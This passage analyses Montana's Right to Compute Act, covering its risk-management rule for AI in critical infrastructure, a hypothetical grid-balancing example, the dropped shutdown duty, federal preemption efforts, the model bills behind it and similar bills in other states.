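In *HJ 4*, the Montana Legislature also asked for a general study of AI, to be finished before 15 September 2026. The study went to Zolnikov's interim committee. O'Connor's outline includes transparency rules, liability for organizations that use AI, and state agencies' own practices, but not AI in critical infrastructure. The study was allotted about six hours of staff time a week, or 0.15 of a full-time job.

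### A hypothetical example: an AI system that balances a grid

Suppose a Montana power utility installs a machine learning system to balance its grid. The system raises and lowers the output of power plants to match demand, and in a shortage it selects which customers lose power.

The rule very likely applies. The list of facilities includes electrical control centers and power lines, and the system controls them in part even if human dispatchers can step in. Cutting off a neighborhood's power in January is a consequential decision in the ordinary sense. The utility could call balancing a "narrow procedural task," but that is hard to defend when the system determines who gets heat.

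If the system only forecast demand and a dispatcher set the plants' output, the utility could treat it as preparatory and write no risk management policy. But dispatchers who find the forecasts reliable may stop checking them, until the system is effectively running the grid. The utility could still claim the exception then, because it depends on what the system "is intended to" do.

If the rule applies, the utility has to write the policy, not the vendor that built the system. A sensible policy would limit what the system may do alone and state when dispatchers take over, though the act doesn't explicitly require either. The utility could switch the system on in December and start writing the policy afterward. A judge might infer that it has to finish within a reasonable time, but nothing in the text indicates whether that means a month or a year.

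The introduced bill would have required the utility to have a working way to take the system offline and return control of the grid to dispatchers. The utility would also have had to consider whether an abrupt handover could cause a blackout, and to test its plan for running the grid without the AI. If a faulty sensor then led the system to cut power to half of Billings, the dispatchers would have had a tested procedure to follow. Under the enacted version, they would have one only if the utility had chosen to prepare it.

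### Is a written policy enough?

Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a group that favors light regulation of technology, defends the rule in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). Barkley calls it "governance that adapts as best practices evolve, instead of freezing technology in statute." This argument has some merit, because the act points to the latest version of NIST's framework, which NIST can revise at any time, while Montana's legislature meets every other year. But Barkley also describes the rule as "documented risk management tied to national standards," when a deployer only has to consider those standards.

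There is also a good reason for the low burden. A rural water district may have only two employees. The introduced bill would have required a yearly review of any machine learning system with partial control, even one that only adjusts a pump's speed to save electricity. Limiting the rule to consequential decisions was a reasonable correction.

Neither argument explains why the shutdown duty had to be removed. The duty didn't refer to any technology that could become outdated, and its time limit, "a reasonable amount of time", was very flexible. The amendment could have narrowed the rule to critical systems and kept the duty for those.

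The best argument for removing it is that human control is not always safer. A grid with thousands of batteries and solar panels may need adjustments faster than any dispatcher can make them. The introduced bill required a return to *human* control, which could be the wrong fallback for such a grid. Allowing deployers to fall back on conventional automatic controls would have solved that problem.

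The enacted rule's worst weakness is its timing. The choices that matter most for safety come before a system goes live: whether to use it at all, how much it may do without approval, and whether to keep the manual controls. Manual controls are cheap to keep but expensive to restore, and by the time they are needed again, the workers who knew how to run the plant by hand may have retired. The act allows a deployer to write its policy early but doesn't encourage it. MultiState calls the rule a "pretty narrow safety requirement," and it hardly constrains careless operators, who most need a safety rule.

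The amendment may also make stronger rules harder to adopt. The introduced bill named the ability to shut down AI in critical infrastructure as a compelling government interest, and the enacted act names the risk management policy instead. Suppose a state agency ordered dam operators to keep a manual override. Preventing a flood is surely a compelling interest, but under the act the agency would also have to show that less restrictive means wouldn't work. An operator could argue that the legislature had already chosen such a means, a written policy. The agency should win if it can show that a written policy alone won't stop a malfunctioning system, but it would have had much less to prove under the introduced bill.

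## Federal AI law and the campaign for similar acts in other states

In the act's preamble, the Montana Legislature objects that "federal and state governments increasingly propose far-reaching restrictions" on private computing. The act binds only the state, its counties and cities, and their agencies, so it does not limit federal restrictions. Section 6 says that nothing in the act preempts federal law, and no state law could, because the US Constitution puts federal law above state law.

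Congress can restrict computing in Montana as freely as it could before the Right to Compute Act. It can also stop Montana from regulating AI, and since 2025 some members have tried several times to stop every state from doing so.

### Zolnikov on Washington and the states

Zolnikov has said little in public about whether Congress should override state AI laws. He discussed the states' role most fully in the American Thinker interview of June 2025, when the Senate was considering a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws. He said that states had left digital regulation to the federal government until it became clear that it could not or would not keep up. He saw a benefit in the result, "50 experiments, the lab of democracy," but also a drawback, because many of the new laws came from people who hear the negatives of a technology and miss its benefits. The interview mentions neither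 the moratorium nor a national standard.

Those remarks could support either side of the preemption debate, since fifty experiments are a reason to leave the states alone and bad state laws are the usual reason to stop them. The open letter he signed in December 2024 was written on the assumption that states would make AI policy, but it predates the moratorium. Three other Montana legislators signed a letter against federal preemption in June 2026. He did not, but neither did most state legislators, so his absence is weak evidence of his position.

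He has been clearer about governments below the state. In remarks to VKTR, a technology news site, quoted in the forum thread *Right to compute laws may be coming to your state this year*, he said that except for safety or security, "other jurisdictions cannot limit the use of AI or computation." His support for experimentation by the 50 states apparently doesn't extend to Montana's counties. His statement is roughly true of the state's cities and counties, but Congress and the Montana legislature can still limit the use of AI and computation for other reasons.

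### Would federal preemption displace the act?

The moratorium was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that the House passed in May 2025. It would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing any law that specifically targets AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. The House text exempted laws whose main purpose was to remove legal obstacles to AI, so the Montana act's limits on government would have stayed in force. Its infrastructure rule probably would not have, because that rule applies only to AI and places a duty on the companies that use it.

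The moratorium and the act also differ in reach. Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* stresses that the moratorium exempted "generally applicable" laws. The act has no such exemption, so a county's ordinary zoning code can fall under it. But the moratorium would have blocked AI-specific laws regardless of their justification, while the act lets a government defend its rule in court.

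In June 2025, 260 state lawmakers, split almost evenly between the parties, asked the Senate to remove the moratorium. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* names Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, as one of the two lead signers. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That November, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* reports that at least 280 state lawmakers objected. Congress left preemption out of that bill too.

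President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It directs federal agencies to sue states over their AI laws and to withhold some funding, and it calls for a proposal that Congress could enact. The lawyers VanDruff and Gorecki (2025) note in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* that the order "does not itself preempt state laws." An executive order generally can't do so without authority from Congress. The order criticizes Colorado's AI act by name, but Montana's act is an unlikely target because it makes state regulation harder.

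The order's exceptions matter more for Montana. The subjects that the proposed federal law should leave to the states, as quoted by the law firm Moore & Van Allen, include "AI compute and data center infrastructure," other than generally applicable permitting reforms. People now invoke the act over data centers. If Congress followed the order, federal law would leave Montana's counties their power over data centers, but the act would still limit how they used it.

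In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state AI laws for three years. StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reports that state lawmakers objected again. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that the draft would override state laws "related to the development of any AI model" without replacing them with federal protections.

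That is the opponents' summary, and a court that read the final wording as broadly as they do might find that a law protecting model development is "related to" model development. This would have little effect. With state rules on model development already suspended, the act would have nothing left to block in that field, and it would still apply to zoning and to rules on how people use AI. The infrastructure rule would probably survive too, because it binds organizations that use AI systems, not those that develop them. A Senate draft reported in September 2026 raises the same issue. A clause limited to state laws that regulate AI would leave most of the act in place, but one covering every state law about AI might not.

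An August 2026 commentary in Fortune, *Congress needs an AI framework now*, described lawmakers as still fighting over whether states should keep the power to pass AI laws, and on which subjects.

Guffey and Tommy Pope, both South Carolina Republicans, signed the June 2026 letter and also sponsor a right-to-compute bill in their own state. The two positions are compatible because a legislature that passes such an act limits its own agencies and cities and can repeal the act at the next session, but it cannot repeal a federal ban.

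### Who wrote the texts

The campaign began before Montana's bill. In January 2024 Haltia.AI, a company that makes personal AI products, began promoting a "#RightToCompute," partly inspired by the investor Marc Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Haltia.AI Advocates for #RightToCompute* (2024). At about the same time, Steve Cobb launched a right-to-compute website. Cobb had earlier moved to New Hampshire with the Free State Project, which recruits libertarians to the state, and got to know Keith Ammon, a Republican state representative. By early 2025 Cobb was living in Germany and working for an AI startup based in Dubai, according to Pluribus News. The startup was probably Haltia.AI.

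Cobb wrote a model policy and gave Ammon the idea for an amendment to New Hampshire's constitution. Cobb was worried about SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety requirements on the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Ammon instead worried that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI could favor major companies over startups. "We don't want three giant companies controlling the whole space," he said.

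The model act on the Right to Compute website, apparently Cobb's, differs greatly from Montana's. It bases the right on freedom of thought, on the theory that computers are to thought as the printing press was to speech. It provides that "No law shall limit a person's computing power or access," with no exception for a compelling interest. It would also bar local governments from setting special noise limits for computing or charging it higher utility rates than similar users pay, after allowing for the cost of service, protections that would suit Bitcoin mines at least as well as individuals.

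Montana's text came from the Frontier Institute, where Zolnikov is a board member. The third text is a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of state legislators and businesses that writes such bills. According to the James Madison Institute, ALEC adopted the model on 11 August 2025, four months after Montana's act became law.

ALEC almost certainly copied Montana's law, although Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* could give the opposite impression by calling the law "nearly identical to model legislation drafted by" ALEC. ALEC's model act has nine sections, but its definitions apply only to "sections 1 through 7," which is the right number for Montana's act. The model also repeats Montana's unclear clause about restrictions that infringe "citizens' fundamental rights," so any state that adopts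 it will face the same argument over which restrictions it covers.

| | Right to Compute's model | Montana's act | ALEC's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the right | Freedom of thought | Property and free expression | Property, with a blank for each state's constitutional provisions |
| Legal test | No law may limit computing power | Compelling interest and narrow tailoring | Same as Montana |
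| AI in critical infrastructure | No rule | Deployer must write a risk management policy | No duty |
| Data centers | No special utility rates or local rules for computing | Preventing nuisances is a compelling interest | Same as Montana |

ALEC left out the infrastructure rule, which requires operators to write risk management policies, but still lists such policies as a compelling interest. State Policy Network's guide to these laws, by Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, says the leading ones pair freedom with safeguards, "often through risk management policies and human oversight requirements," and that Montana's "does exactly this." Montana's act requires a risk management policy but no human oversight, and ALEC's version requires neither.

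The promoters are mostly free-market groups, joined by a few companies. Haltia.AI and ASIMOV Protocol, both co-founded by Talal Thabet, support the Right to Compute campaign, according to Western Montana News. Americans for Prosperity, part of the political network built by Charles Koch and his late brother David, recommends both Montana's act and the ALEC model in its *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026). ALEC's toolkit for state lawmakers, which Broadband Breakfast covered in March in *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026), includes that model among seven. It is unclear how much money any of them has put into the bills. Adam Thierer, who praised Montana's bill when it appeared, says in R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* that he had no part in writing the original.

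Zolnikov's role outside Montana looks modest. He sponsored the first such bill to pass, he explains it to reporters, and ALEC adopted its text. The Frontier Institute does more to promote the act in other states. Its chief executive, Kendall Cotton, went on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, to discuss why other states might follow Montana (Frazier and Cotton, 2026). The host, Kevin Frazier, is a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute.

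### Bills in other states

| State | Measure | Sponsors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | CACR 6 (2025), constitutional amendment | Keith Ammon, Bob Lynn, Lex Berezhny | House killed it, 7 January 2026 |
| New Hampshire | HB 1124 (2026) | Ammon and four others | House passed it, 11 March 2026; Senate sent it to interim study, 14 May |
| Ohio | HB 392 (2025) | Tex Fischer, Steve Demetriou | In a House committee as of March 2026 |
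| South Carolina | H 4657 (2025–26 session) | Brandon Guffey, Tommy Pope, Melissa Oremus | Introduced; still pending in early 2026 |

Gizmodo adds that South Dakota lawmakers considered a similar bill and that one in Idaho, apparently Senate Bill 1067, failed in committee.

New Hampshire has tried hardest to adopt a similar measure. CACR 6 provided that individuals' right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed" (New Hampshire Liberty Alliance, *CACR6 (2025) Detail*, 2025). Ammon, who called it a "conversation starter," introduced it two weeks before Zolnikov introduced Montana's bill. The House Judiciary Committee kept it for most of a year and then voted 17–0 against it (New Hampshire General Court, *CACR6*, 2025), and the full House rejected it by voice vote.

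Ammon's replacement bill, HB 1124, started through the House the same day. It proposed an ordinary statute that used Montana's legal test and based the right on privacy as well as property and expression. At the hearing, Ammon had an AI tool testify aloud to the committee. The House Commerce Committee approved the bill 15–0, and the House passed it. But the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 5–0 to send it to interim study, and the Senate agreed, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026). Interim study usually ends a bill in the second year of a New Hampshire legislative term, and Ammon or someone else would have to file a new one.

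The dockets record the votes but not the reasons for them. A commerce committee favored the idea and two judiciary committees did not, which may be relevant because judiciary committees consider how courts will read a text. An absolute constitutional right would also have been far harder to correct than a statute, because New Hampshire voters must approve any constitutional amendment.

Ohio's bill keeps a version of Montana's infrastructure rule. According to the Ohio Legislature's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* page, the bill's purpose is to "limit further regulation of certain computational systems" and to require risk management policies where AI controls critical infrastructure. The South Carolina bill also requires risk management policies. In testimony published by the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, a supporter found Ohio's definition of a compelling interest looser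 than Montana's. That would make restrictions easier to defend in Ohio. Ohio's bill will die if it hasn't passed by the end of 2026, when the legislature's two-year session ends.

### The case for copying the act

Supporters first point to the number of state AI bills. The Mackinac Center cited more than 600 in two months of 2025, and MultiState was tracking 986 by late April. In its testimony for HB 1124, ALEC argues that growing legal complexity will burden small and medium-sized businesses most. These businesses would face liability and reporting duties without a large company's legal department, which is a real drawback of any complicated law.

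The number of bills is a poor measure of that cost. In its review of the year, MultiState (2025) counted more than 1,000 bills but found that only a small fraction would have imposed broad mandates on AI developers. Most of the laws it reported in the week of its article on Montana were about sexual deepfakes, and one created a study committee. Montana's act itself lists protection from deepfakes as a compelling interest.

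A right-to-compute act also can't do much about differences among state laws. A Billings company that sells hiring software to employers in Denver has to comply with Colorado's law regardless of Montana's. Federal preemption would be the remedy if this patchwork is the problem, and the Reason Foundation consistently supports both preemption and right-to-compute acts. Fortune's commentary disputes that there is a patchwork, arguing that the few states that have acted are setting de facto national standards.

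A better argument concerns the courts. The newsletter essay *The Right to Compute* predicts that judges in 49 states will treat AI laws like ordinary economic regulation and presume that "the legislature did its homework without even asking or checking," while judges in Montana will look harder. The essay is right about how deferential courts usually are. But later, more specific state statutes override the act, so the closer review applies only to county ordinances and agency rules. Montana judges would be nearly as deferential as judges elsewhere when reviewing a new state law, which is the case the essay discusses.

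The same problem weakens the claim in State Policy Network's guide that a right to compute "would give Coloradans a defense" against Colorado's AI act. A general statute passed after that act would probably not repeal it by implication. A constitutional right would provide the defense, but New Hampshire's House rejected the constitutional version. The petition *Right to Compute* asks Congress and every state legislature to propose constitutional amendments modeled on New Hampshire's. A federal amendment is the only measure in the campaign that could restrain the federal government.

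### The case against

Opponents fear that these acts would defeat safety and consumer rules before anyone had tried them. A comment in a forum thread started by ohjeez (2026) quotes the VKTR article, in which someone named Wilcox says the acts are meant to set a bar that "most oversight can't clear." Wilcox predicts legal challenges to pre-release safety tests, algorithmic bias audits, and transparency requirements.

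ALEC makes almost the same prediction and welcomes it. It testified to New Hampshire legislators on HB 1124 that the government would have to justify new burdens "before they can take effect." But under the act's test, a new rule takes effect as usual, and someone has to sue and persuade a judge to suspend it. The threat of a suit may still deter a small city from adopting a rule, because the city has to pay its lawyers whether or not it wins.

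Whether a similar act would block a rule depends on who made the rule. In November 2025 the Abundance Institute (2025) gave Zolnikov's interim committee a list of policies not to follow. The list included Colorado's AI act, California's SB 53, New York State's RAISE Act and New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of some hiring software. If New York State copied Montana's act, the city's law would have to pass the act's test. Preventing job discrimination is surely a compelling interest, so the argument would be about tailoring. An employer could say that the city should punish biased hiring when it finds it and leave other employers' software alone. The city would reply that rejected applicants rarely learn that software rejected them, which is a good reason for an audit. But the RAISE Act, a state statute about the most powerful AI models, would stand if the legislature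 wanted it to.

State agencies would face the same risk as the city. On a broad reading of the act, an insurance commissioner who used an old law against unfair pricing to make insurers test their algorithms would have to defend the rule under strict scrutiny. Legislatures often write consumer laws in general terms and leave the details to agencies, especially for technology that changes between sessions. An act like Montana's makes this approach riskier, so a legislature that wants the rules to survive a legal challenge has to write more of them into the statute.

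Gizmodo reports a different complaint from critics, that the acts could mainly benefit large corporations, much as "right-to-work" laws present limits on unions as individual freedom. It notes that the acts come as Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI spend billions on data centers. Timing alone is weak evidence of motive, since Ammon drafted his amendment partly because he thought federal rules would favor the largest companies. The differences between the texts are better evidence. Cobb's website refers to a person's power to think, and a home user could rely on its flat ban on limits without proving anything about government interests. Under ALEC's model, that user would have to argue a multi-part test in court, which a data center developer can afford much more easily.
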